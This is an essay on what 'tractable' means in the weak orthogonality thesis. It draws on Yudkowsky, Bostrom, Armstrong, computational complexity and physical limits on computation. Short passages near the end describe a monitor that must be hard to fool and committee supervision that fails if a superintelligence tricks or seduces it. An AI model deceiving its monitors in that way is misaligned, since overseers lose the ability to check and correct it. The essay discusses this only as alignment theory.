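# What counts as a tractable goal in the weak orthogonality thesis

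## The weak orthogonality thesis and its condition

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible minds, how intelligent an agent is does not determine what it wants. A machine could be superb at planning and prediction and still care only about the number of paperclips in the universe, to use the stock example. People who worry about AI safety use the thesis mainly to argue that a system will not necessarily behave well just because it is very smart.

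The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky split the thesis into a weak and a strong form. According to the weak form, an agent that optimises for paperclips is possible because making paperclips is a *tractable* goal. Most of the argument over orthogonality concerns whether such an agent is possible, and the tractability condition gets much less attention than it deserves.

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives a rough test for whether a system has goals, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it, ice cream is probably among its goals. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation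 it can meet. A crude example is "buy wire when wire is cheap, bend it, repeat".

A utility function, written U, gives each outcome a score, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher scores. For the paperclip maker, U could be the total number of paperclips in the universe, as in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). Even this leaves open whether a paperclip's lifespan counts. Yudkowsky at one point corrects "paperclips" to "paperclip-seconds", so that a clip that lasts a thousand years counts for more than one melted down the next morning. An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. Counting paperclips requires an ontology that contains paperclips, or at least wire and shapes from which to define them.

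### Bostrom's "more or less"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. His claim is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are sensible. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is enough for Bostrom's argument.

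The "more or less" covers three exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because they would take up too much memory. An agent may also have motives only if they connect with its decision processes, which would also take processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom calls these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon replied in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012) that at least two of them look strong to him.

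Whoever is right about that, Bostrom's three exceptions concern whether the goal fits inside the agent and whether the agent can have it and stay intelligent. They don't rule out a goal for being hard, or even impossible, to achieve.

Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, taken literally, is false. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove) of a more intelligent version of itself. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of "feasible complexity" and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal is too complex if writing it down takes five planets' worth of material, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. The restricted thesis still allows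 hopeless goals. For example, Armstrong accepts the goal of disproving modus ponens (the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B") within classical logic. The agent would pursue it by searching for an inconsistency in classical logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

Others have worded the thesis more broadly. Vincent Müller and his co-author, who criticise its use in arguments about existential risk, put it as "Any level of intelligence can go along with any goal", without the qualifier "more or less". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) goes further and allows optimisers that pursue any state of the world, "possible or not". Yudkowsky's condition instead restricts which goals the thesis covers.

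### The weak form and the strong form

Yudkowsky gives his version of the weak thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style entry now hosted on LessWrong. He writes that "Since the goal of making paperclips is tractable", there is an agent that optimises that goal "somewhere in the design space", meaning among all the minds that anyone could in principle specify.

Read literally, this sentence is only about paperclips. The general version, with an arbitrary U in place of paperclips, has to be inferred from the surrounding text, chiefly from the motto "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." In the entry's opening line, Yudkowsky speaks of arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal and mentions no condition, so anyone who stops reading there comes away with a broader claim than the one he goes on to defend.

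The strong form adds that the agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or have odd defects in how it reflects on itself. The only difficulty in being such an agent is working out which policies lead to high U-scores. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose a paperclip maker could keep at its task only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that the defect also capped its intelligence. A paperclip maker would still exist, as the weak form requires, but only with a defect that the strong form says is unnecessary.

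It is less clear how little extra difficulty the strong form allows. In the comments under the entry, Yudkowsky suggested to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high on either standard. *The Obliqueness Thesis* measures program length instead. On the strong form, the code for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. The weak form has no efficiency requirement, so even an extremely wasteful paperclip maximiser would satisfy it.

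Yudkowsky also changed the thesis from a claim about "creating" an agent to one about its "existence". The earlier wording, which appears in the revision history of Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, says there is no extra difficulty in creating an agent to pursue a goal. The change weakens the thesis from a claim about engineering to one about logical possibility. I think the weaker version is right for a claim about possible minds, since a design may exist that nobody knows how to build.

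### The payment test

How would anyone tell whether a goal is tractable? Yudkowsky's answer in the Arbital entry is a thought experiment. Powerful aliens turn up and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Nobody would find this intellectually baffling. People would buy wire and build factories, and they would go on growing food, since the starving make few paperclips. Behind the ease of the task are two factual questions:

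1. How many paperclips would result if I followed policy π₀?
2. How can I find a policy π for which the answer to question 1 is high?

For a general U, answering the first question means estimating the expected score E[U | π₀], and answering the second means finding a policy that makes the estimate large. Neither answer depends on the asker's motives. The price of wire, for example, is the same for someone who wants money and someone who just wants paperclips. So if a paid human can answer both questions well enough, a system could also answer them and act on the answers without payment, "because paperclips are what it wants".

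This argument has a gap, because the paid human wants paperclips as a means, while the thesis is about an agent that wants them as an end. Yudkowsky supplies the missing step in a companion Arbital entry, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, which he wrote to answer a different objection, that agents who want resources for their own sake will always outdo agents who want them for paperclips. He imagines the maximiser's plan as a chain of increasingly specific subgoals. It starts near the top with getting matter under control and continues down through building interstellar probes, laying the next twenty sets of rails for a titanium cart, and, at the twenty-fifth step, moving a controller upward. Nearly all the thinking goes into the lower subgoals, and each of them already has to avoid wrecking the ones above it, so changing the goal at the very top should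 change the total effort very little.

In the aliens' offer, the paid human has a chain of goals with "get rich" at the top and "make paperclips" just beneath. Removing the top goal leaves the paperclip maker's plan. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, but it is hard to see where it would fail for paperclips.

Armstrong gives a forerunner of the test. He argues that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with goal G can exist must also hold that a human society with ample resources and a strong motive to achieve G could not do it, because the society would itself be such an agent. He finds that conclusion extraordinary. In a note to a related claim about *designing* such an agent, he adds that the motive might be a threat from a truthful and powerful being.

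The test does not settle who receives the offer. In his general restatement, Yudkowsky writes of what "you (or a superintelligent version of you)" could work out. The parenthesis matters a great deal because many goals that no living person could achieve might be routine for a superintelligence. He also makes the comparison a matter of degree, so that an agent with U as its final goal can achieve at least as high a U-score as the paid party could. If the paid party could make no progress on a goal, such as his example of forcing a cryptographic hash of the whole universe to come out as zero, the comparison does not guarantee that the agent could make any.

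### What follows from the condition

With an arbitrary goal in place of paperclips, the weak thesis has this form:

*If U is tractable, then there is at least one possible agent that optimises U.*

Tractability is a sufficient condition in the weak thesis, so the thesis implies nothing about intractable goals. There may be agents that optimise them to some degree, agents that pursue them and always fail, or no such agents at all. A commenter under *The Obliqueness Thesis* asks why an agent's goals should need to be tractable, given that humans often want things beyond their abilities. The weak thesis does not require an agent's goals to be tractable, so this objection fails against it, but it is a good objection to anyone who infers from the thesis that no agent can have an intractable goal. Armstrong's logician, who is looking for a disproof of modus ponens, has an impossible goal without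 being able to optimise it.

The conclusion also claims only that, for any tractable goal, at least one possible design can have it. Yudkowsky grants that particular architectures may be unable to take particular goals, and an example of one would not refute the weak thesis. A critic has to show that there is a tractable goal that no possible design can have.

Existence claims of this kind can seem too easy to support. Yudkowsky points out that if we consider minds a million bits wide, "some mind has property P" gets 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. He admits that the same reasoning would support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and that a sceptic could take it to establish only an "ultraweak" version, on which the paperclip minds might be feeble or absurdly complicated. A commenter on the Arbital entry replies that there are also a great many integers, yet none has two distinct prime factorisations.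 A large number of candidates is therefore not enough to show that one of them has a given property. The tractability condition gives better support than the number of possible minds because it concerns the goal itself.

The same commenter worries that the thesis is a tautology if the "space of goals" just means whatever goals powerful agents can have. Likewise, if "tractable" means "such that some agent can optimise it", the weak thesis is true by definition. The payment test avoids this problem. Under the test, U is tractable if someone with *other* final goals could work out how to achieve it. The conclusion is about agents that have U as their final goal, so it doesn't follow from the condition by definition.

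The thesis also contains no probabilities. Bostrom noted that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers miss this distinction. It separates three claims: that almost any pairing is possible, that unfriendly AI is reasonably likely, and that intelligence and motivation are statistically independent. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility. The polls are far too small and too sensitive to phrasing to be strong evidence, but they illustrate a real confusion.

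*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be a good reason to expect few paperclip maximisers, but it would count against the weak thesis only if it applied to every possible mind, including those that did not evolve.

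### Another use of "weak" and "strong"

Miller and colleagues use the same two adjectives for a different distinction. Theirs concerns the environment in which an agent finds itself.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | If a goal is tractable, at least one possible agent optimises it. | Such an agent need be no more complicated, inefficient or defective than the goal requires. |
| Miller and colleagues | For more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence, there are environments in which the two are compatible. | In any environment whatever, more or less any pairing is compatible. |

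Their argument is about bargaining. Suppose an AI would benefit if Alice played nice, and promises her a reward for doing so. Once she has played nice, the AI has no further reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this and plays mean. The AI would better achieve its present goal if it could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it disliked breaking promises. Where the AI is by far the most powerful agent around, it faces no such pressure to rewrite itself, and the authors accept the full orthogonality thesis. They expect some rewriting among a few strong rivals. In a fierce competition between equals, they expect an AI to give up nearly all of its original goal, keeping perhaps a small weight on paperclips.

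These are counterexamples to their strong thesis but, as they say, not to their weak one. The counterexamples don't refute Yudkowsky's weak form either, since a single paperclip maker in a universe without rivals is enough to make it true of paperclips. Only his pair of theses includes a tractability condition.

### What "tractable" might demand

The goal of making paperclips meets the tractability condition so easily that there is no need to spell out what the condition requires. But the condition has several separate requirements, and other goals can meet some of them while failing others.

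The agent must be able to *represent* the goal. A goal that takes five planets' worth of description, Armstrong's example, fails this requirement whatever its content. The agent must also be able to *evaluate* the goal, which means working out at least roughly how well an outcome or a policy scores. This is Yudkowsky's first factual question. A goal might be short to write down and still have scores that no one can calculate.

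The agent may also need to *observe* whether things are going well. Armstrong bases part of his case on "measurable" goals, which a designer can pair with a reward signal, and in a footnote he sets aside the "subtle issues" that measurement raises. The agent has to *search* for a policy that scores high. This is Yudkowsky's second question, and the one closest to what computer scientists usually mean by tractability. Yudkowsky defines the word to cover only the search for external actions that achieve external goals.

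Lastly, the agent has to *keep* the goal as it learns. A paperclip maker that comes to describe the world in terms of quantum fields needs a way to identify paperclips in those terms. Bostrom mentions in a note that an agent whose ontology changes might translate its old goal into the new terms. The payment test gives little help with this, because the person who takes the aliens' money already knows what a paperclip is and can ask the aliens if in doubt.

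## Computational tractability: how hard it is to find good actions

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives an example of a goal that fails the tractability condition. An agent wants the SHA-512 cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state, in some digital encoding, to equal zero as often as possible. Yudkowsky calls this goal exceptionally intractable, and nobody would know how to start pursuing it, however much the aliens offered to pay.

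SHA-512 is a standard hash function that turns a file into a string of 512 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the output, with no known pattern that anyone can exploit. The standard only covers files of up to about 10^38 bits, so someone would have to extend it for a file that describes the universe. The goal is hopeless because the agent can't read the file, and even if it could, it couldn't work backwards from the hash.

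### The file nobody can read

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the matter in the observable universe can register about 10^90 bits, and only by using every degree of freedom of every particle. A computer inside the universe contains only a small share of those particles, so it can't store a copy of the whole universe. An exact quantum state is even harder to store, since describing n quantum bits can take 2^n numbers. Measuring a quantum system also tends to disturb it.

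Partial knowledge is useless for controlling the hash, because one wrong bit in the file changes the hash unpredictably. A paperclip maker can act on partial knowledge, since it can buy wire even if it is wrong about the position of every star.

So whatever the agent does, its best estimate of the chance that the hash is zero at a given moment stays at one in 2^512. It can estimate how well policy π₀ would do, but the estimate is the same for every policy, so it has no reason to prefer any action to another. A zero is also very unlikely to come up by luck. If someone had taken the hash once in every Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds) since the big bang, the expected number of zeros so far would be about 10^-93.

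### The hash nobody can invert

Now suppose the agent gets a much easier task. It may write any file, and it wants the file's hash to be all zeros. Such a file very probably exists, though nobody has proved it. The best known way to find one on an ordinary computer is essentially to try one file after another, which takes about 2^512 trials, or 10^154.

Lloyd's paper gives something to compare this with. He starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, by which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The energy of the matter within the cosmic horizon is roughly its density ρ times c² times a volume of c³t³, where c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. Running all of it as a computer for a time t gives, up to small factors,

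number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

The brute-force search needs 10^34 times as many operations as Lloyd's figure for the universe's past, even if each trial counts as one operation, and a real hash takes thousands. Waiting doesn't help much, because *Universal Limits on Computation* derives a finite limit on the computing that any observer can do in the future of an accelerating universe, and that limit is comparable to Lloyd's figure.

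Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds one marked item among N in about √N steps. A quantum computer could therefore find the all-zero hash in about 2^256 steps, or 10^77, which is far below Lloyd's limit. It could also search all combinations of 500 bits in about 2^250 steps. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro overlooks this in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014), where he starts from a slightly larger version of Lloyd's figure, 10^122 operations or roughly 2^406, and concludes that the universe could not complete that search even if it were one enormous quantum computer. His conclusion is true of a search that tries each combination in turn.

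The hash is still impractical to invert. Omohundro also cites Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that works at the limits of physics and performs at most 10^51 operations per second. Even at one operation per step, it would need 10^26 seconds for the quantum search, more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. But the obstacle is now time and engineering, rather than the size of the universe as it was for the brute-force search.

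A weaker target makes the task easy. Finding a file whose hash only has to begin with 40 zero bits takes about 2^40 trials, or 10^12, which a machine testing a billion files a second can finish in under twenty minutes. Bitcoin miners earn money by doing a version of this task with a related hash function, so for modest numbers of zeros, people already pass the payment test in practice, on an industrial scale.

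Each additional leading zero doubles the work. Between 40 zeros and 512, the task goes from taking minutes to requiring a nation's resources to being impossible under known physics, with no natural place to draw a line. Tractability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the available resources and on how U assigns scores, as well as on the goal. If U counts the leading zeros, an agent with more computing power scores higher, and even a weak agent scores something. But if U gives points only for all 512 zeros, every policy is about equally good for any realistic agent.

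### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists usually use "tractable" in a more exact sense, which Aaronson (2011) explains for outsiders in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. It depends on how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n or n², but not if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the fastest known method for recovering the prime factors from a product takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

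Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar. You could rate each ingredient separately and take everything you like, which means one visit per ingredient. But then you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, two things that taste good apart and disgusting together. To be certain of the best salad you would have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 of them, and at one a second that takes 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 *billion* years for 60, which must be a slip, since ten more ingredients multiply the work by only 1,024.)

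The best-known classes are named after these limits. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a filled-in sudoku. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most experts believe P is smaller than NP, although no one has proved it.

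All of this concerns the worst case. An algorithm counts as efficient only if it is fast on even the hardest example of each size, so a problem can be hard in this sense even if most of the examples people meet are easy. Aaronson admits that the line between polynomial and exponential time can also mislead, since an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential but would be faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. He defends the distinction as a good working rule because polynomial time has so often turned out to be fast enough.

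### Planning, and why paperclips fail too

The usual model for finding good actions is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of a list of states, and the agent picks an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected reward.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how the difficulty of finding good actions depends on what the agent can see. They left open the case of an agent that sees only part of the state and has no fixed deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, showed that this case is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every instance, however long it runs.

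| What the agent sees | Deadline | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Fixed or none | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | Fixed | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Fixed | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | None | Undecidable |

An agent that sees nothing has an easier problem than one that sees a little, because its plan is only a list of actions. An agent with some information needs an instruction for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that even after unlimited computing in advance, such an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy with a fast program and a modest memory.

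One could restrict the search to simpler policies, as *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* does for partly observed processes with a fixed deadline. Its two results happen to match Yudkowsky's two factual questions. Calculating how well a given small policy would do is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, so even evaluating a policy is hard in the worst case. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, roughly the problems one could solve by guessing a policy and using a machine that does the first calculation instantly.

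The polynomial result in the top row is also of limited use, because it assumes that someone has listed all the states. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when a system is described this compactly, computing the best policy provably takes more than polynomial time.

Maximizing paperclips is no easier than solving these planning problems, because we can replace the rewards in any of them with paperclips. An agent that could make the most paperclips in *every* environment could therefore solve every problem of the kind that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable. Their result also covers making roughly the most paperclips when rewards are undiscounted, as they are for an agent that values a paperclip in the next millennium as highly as one today.

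Our universe allows only a finite amount of computing, so no real agent has an unlimited horizon, and the problem is decidable for real agents. But a decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Aaronson describes a similar case that Gödel raised in a letter to von Neumann. Whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols is decidable, because a computer could check all 2^1000 candidates, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

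If "tractable" meant solvable in the worst case, the weak thesis would not apply to paperclips, the one goal that Yudkowsky's sentence mentions. The condition has to mean something weaker. A reasonable candidate is that an agent can reliably do better than by doing nothing, in the kinds of environment that the thesis is about. The limit on environments is needed because paperclips might be locked behind an unsolvable puzzle in an arbitrary environment, whereas in ours an agent can buy wire to make them. On this reading, paperclips are a tractable goal, and so is the file whose hash begins with 40 zeros. The hash of the universe is not, because no action gives a better chance of success than doing nothing.

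### Are moral goals harder?

Stenseke applies worst-case analysis to ethics and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He examines problems posed by moral theories that judge actions by their consequences, by rules, or by the agent's character, and finds that most of these problems are intractable. An agent that cares about consequences has to choose among many possible plans, infer what causes what, and act in environments that change and are only partly visible. An agent that follows rules faces difficulties of logic and meaning, and a machine meant to acquire good character from examples faces the computational demands of learning.

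The difficulties Stenseke finds with consequences come from planning in general, and they make perfect paperclip machines impossible too. His results therefore don't show that benevolence fails the tractability condition while paperclip-making passes it. They do show that a moral agent must trade the best decision against a timely one, as a self-driving ambulance would have to do. He also thinks that if human moral thinking has to be tractable, this limits the problems a moral theory can reasonably require people to solve.

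Acting morally may still be harder than making paperclips under the weaker standard, because the difficulties with meaning have no obvious counterpart for an agent that only has to recognise paperclips. Yudkowsky also hedges here, counting nice AIs among the possible designs *to the extent* that a person offered a billion dollars for being nice to someone could work out what to do. We can't use complexity theory to determine how well a person could work this out.

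### A single goal has no complexity class

A more basic problem with using these classes in the weak thesis is that they apply to *families* of problems, in which n can grow, and a single goal in a single world has no n.

By the textbook definition, no individual question is intractable, because some program simply prints the correct answer. For example, to the question of whether any 600-bit file has an all-zero SHA-512 hash, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Nobody knows which, but the correct program exists and runs instantly. If such a file exists, there is also a short program that contains the file and prints it instantly.

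The word "undecidable" can cause the same confusion because it has two meanings. Madani and colleagues use it for a family of problems that no single algorithm can solve. Logicians also use it for an individual statement that a given formal system can neither prove nor disprove. A commenter in the forum debate over the thesis used this second sense to argue that goals inherit undecidability. If the best way to achieve goal Y depends on an undecidable statement X, then the question of which action best achieves Y is undecidable too. The commenter argued that this does not count against the strong thesis, which already makes an exception for the difficulty of the goal itself.

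That seems right, since someone paid to achieve Y would be stuck on X just as an agent that wanted Y for its own sake would be. But Y inherits the difficulty of X only when the task is to find the *best* action. The commenter notes that people can have evidence about a statement without a proof. The commenter's example is the question of P and NP. If someone showed it to be undecidable, people would go on holding their present opinion and acting on it, though the commenter concedes that cryptographers might prefer to prepare for the unlikely answer. An agent may be able to do well at Y by giving X a probability, or by choosing a plan that works either way. The harm from an undecidable fact therefore depends on how much the fact affects the score. Goals whose score no algorithm can compute are a separate case.

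### The agent with the answers written down

The trick of writing the answer into the program is awkward for the weak thesis because it means a system with a high U-score can exist even if searching for good actions is intractable. Suppose that some policy leads to a high U-score in some environment. One can write any policy as a table with an action for each situation, so one possible system stores this table in memory and looks up each action without searching.

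The trick even works, in a limited way, for the hash of the universe. A machine that only moves a lever left or right 600 times has 2^600 possible sequences of moves, each of which leaves the universe in a slightly different state. If the hashes behave like random numbers, about 2^88 of these sequences will make the hash equal zero at the moment after the last move. If the universe's state also evolves deterministically, some possible machine has one of those sequences stored in 600 bits and achieves Yudkowsky's intractable goal once. Nobody could ever pick out that machine from the others, but the weak thesis doesn't require anyone to, because it claims only that an agent exists.

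Christiano raises a related ambiguity in the comments on the Arbital entry, where he asks whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a very dumb search with an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky uses such agents to show that no law forces every conceivable mind towards the same values. He points to formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and optimise any goal plugged into them. But these agents can try everything, so their goals don't need to be tractable in any ordinary sense.

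So if "optimises" means only "ends up with a high U-score", the tractability condition is unnecessary. Without it, the thesis would say that whenever a good policy exists, some possible system follows it, which is true but almost trivial.

The condition makes a difference only if "optimises" requires more of the agent. An agent acts on its expectations, and the lever machine has none. Yudkowsky's phrase "internal cognition", for what steers outcomes towards high scores, also suggests a stricter requirement. But nobody has a clean test for where looking things up ends and thinking begins, since chess programs do plenty of both, so it would be hard to require that the agent really search and to rule out tables by looking inside.

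A requirement on behaviour is a simpler way to exclude such machines. Armstrong's rough test for whether a system has goals was whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The lever machine fails this test because its stored sequence is no better than any other if the machine starts one second late or an atom moves in a distant galaxy. A paperclip maker with a fixed list of movements fails as soon as someone moves the wire.

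A bigger table could cover more situations, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the agent receives one bit of information per step, a complete table for 300 steps needs more than 10^90 entries, which by Lloyd's figure is more than the matter in the universe could store. A system that computes its actions as it goes can handle the same range of situations with far less memory. If memory and computing time are limited and the agent must succeed across many situations, in most cases only a system that does a fair amount of this computation will qualify.

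Letting the situations vary also repairs the mismatch with complexity theory. "Make paperclips" becomes a family of problems, and we can ask how much more computation it takes to find good actions as the situations become more complicated. The answer depends on which situations are included. The prospects are good for factories with a choice of wire suppliers but hopeless for the undecidable planning problems with paperclip dispensers. "Tractable" therefore describes a goal together with a range of environments and a computational budget, and we have to specify all three before we can check the weak thesis.

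This reading also makes the weak thesis much easier to argue for. If a procedure exists that finds good paperclip-making actions within the budget, connecting its output to factory equipment gives a system that makes paperclips. The system might still stop pursuing that goal, for example because it rewrites itself or builds a successor with other aims. That risk doesn't make a goal intractable under Yudkowsky's definition. If it turned out to be especially hard to *keep* pursuing U whenever U was something other than kindness to all sapient life, he would count that as evidence against orthogonality.

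## Practical tractability: limited agents and partial success

A computational budget belongs to some particular agent, so a goal can be tractable for one agent and hopeless for another. People who argue about orthogonality have at least four kinds of agent in mind:

- an agent with unlimited computation, which couldn't exist in our universe
- any agent that physics allows, whether or not anyone could design it
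- an agent at a given level of ability, such as a clever human
- an agent that people could actually build

Playing chess perfectly means never making a move that turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss. This goal is easy for an agent with unlimited computation. The agent can start from every position in which the game is over and work backwards, marking each earlier position as won, drawn or lost. It then only has to look up its moves.

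Physics seems to allow this too. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, so a table with two bits for each would hold 10^45 bits. At one bit per carbon atom, it would weigh about 2 × 10^19 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" could do the calculation in well under a second, although it has far too little memory to store the result.

A human grandmaster can't play perfect chess for any amount of money, and nobody today can build a machine that does. People have complete tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32. The best programs sometimes get different results against each other from the same starting position, which could never happen between two perfect players.

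A less demanding goal changes the verdict for two of the four agents:

| Tractable for | Perfect chess | Beating the human world champion |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with unlimited computation | Yes | Yes |
| Some physically possible agent | Apparently yes | Yes |
| An agent with a grandmaster's ability | No | Sometimes |
| An agent that people can build today | No | Yes |

Machines have beaten world champions since 1997, so people can build agents that achieve goals they can't achieve themselves.

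The weak thesis only makes sense if the same kind of agent appears on both sides of the "if". Perfect chess is tractable for an agent with unlimited computation, but it doesn't follow that an agent with a grandmaster's ability could optimise it. Yudkowsky's general restatement avoids this problem because it compares a paid person, or a superintelligent version of that person, with a "corresponding agent". Spelled out, the thesis becomes:

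*If agents of some kind could work out how to achieve U for pay, then at least one possible agent of that kind has U as a final goal and does about as well.*

This gives four claims, one for each kind of agent, and they need different evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments about the range of possible minds show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. That covers the first two kinds. For agents people could build, Arbital has a separate claim, "value loadability", that at least one humanly feasible way of developing advanced agents leaves the developers free to choose the utility function. Yudkowsky's stated reason for discussing orthogonality is that people can build a nice AI and can also fail in the attempt. Both claims are about what people can build, so they need other premises besides the existence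 of a suitable design.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, considering unlimited agents and then physically possible ones. He next argues that people who could build human-level AIs could give them a very wide range of goals, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence people could build.

The first step uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it works with any reward signal. In an early draft, Armstrong claimed that it works with any utility function. A commenter replied that AIXI can only maximise functions of its own inputs, and in the published version Armstrong writes more cautiously of "measurable" goals. Armstrong also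 imagines a computer outside the universe that calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside it.

To get from these impossible agents to possible ones, Armstrong imagines asking a super-agent to design an AI that could run in our world and would be as effective as possible at achieving the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent could succeed, the AI it designs is a possible agent, even though the super-agent itself can't exist.

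This argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the "if". When the goal concerns the hash of the universe, the most effective agent physics allows does no better than a rock. The argument therefore yields an effective agent only when limited agents can make progress on the goal. This is Yudkowsky's tractability condition, which Armstrong's own restrictions don't include.

His appeal to a rich and motivated society has the same limitation. A society that set out to disprove modus ponens would presumably fail, and few people would find the failure extraordinary.

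In the second step, Armstrong starts with the range of human motives, which covers saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that if even one person has ever had a goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with the same goal, for instance by copying that person's brain. He then extends the range to goals people pursue under threat. Someone with a gun to their head will walk dogs or put sharks into tanks if told to, and is no less intelligent for it. Armstrong combines the roles of gunman and victim in one program. One part has survival as its overriding goal, and a much simpler part monitors progress towards G and erases the first part if there is none, so the combined system pursues G.

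The monitor must be hard to fool and able to detect whether G is going well, so this only works for goals that the builders can measure. Armstrong's other methods include adding random changes to an agent's goals and building an "anti-agent" that exists only to frustrate someone else's plans. He concludes that people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any "human-comprehensible goal". That range is wide, but narrower than in the first step, where nobody had to understand the goal to install it.

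Armstrong distinguishes two ways his thesis could fail for superintelligences. *Convergence* would mean that every superintelligence designed by humans ends up with one of a few goals. *Incompleteness* would mean only that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks convergence is very unlikely because designers who wanted a goal G would do everything they could to stop their creation from drifting away from it. He quotes an online commentator who asks how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough on its own to refute the thesis.

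His best argument here uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a given decision would lead to. If a human-level AI with goal G can ask the oracle about its options and then choose the best one, the two together form a superintelligence with goal G.

The oracle answers the first of Yudkowsky's two questions, how well a given policy would do, but leaves the human-level partner to find good policies. In chess that would be enough, because each position has only a few dozen moves to ask about. An engineering project has far more options than anyone could list, and the partner would only ask about plans that occurred to it. The pair would do better if the oracle also suggested plans, but then the oracle would have to search for ways to achieve G. Armstrong could reply that any superintelligence must be able to do this for *some*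 goal, and that it would be odd if nobody could redirect that ability toward G. That seems plausible, though it is close to what he set out to prove.

He also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs supervise the superintelligence, and concedes that this fails if it can trick or seduce any such committee.

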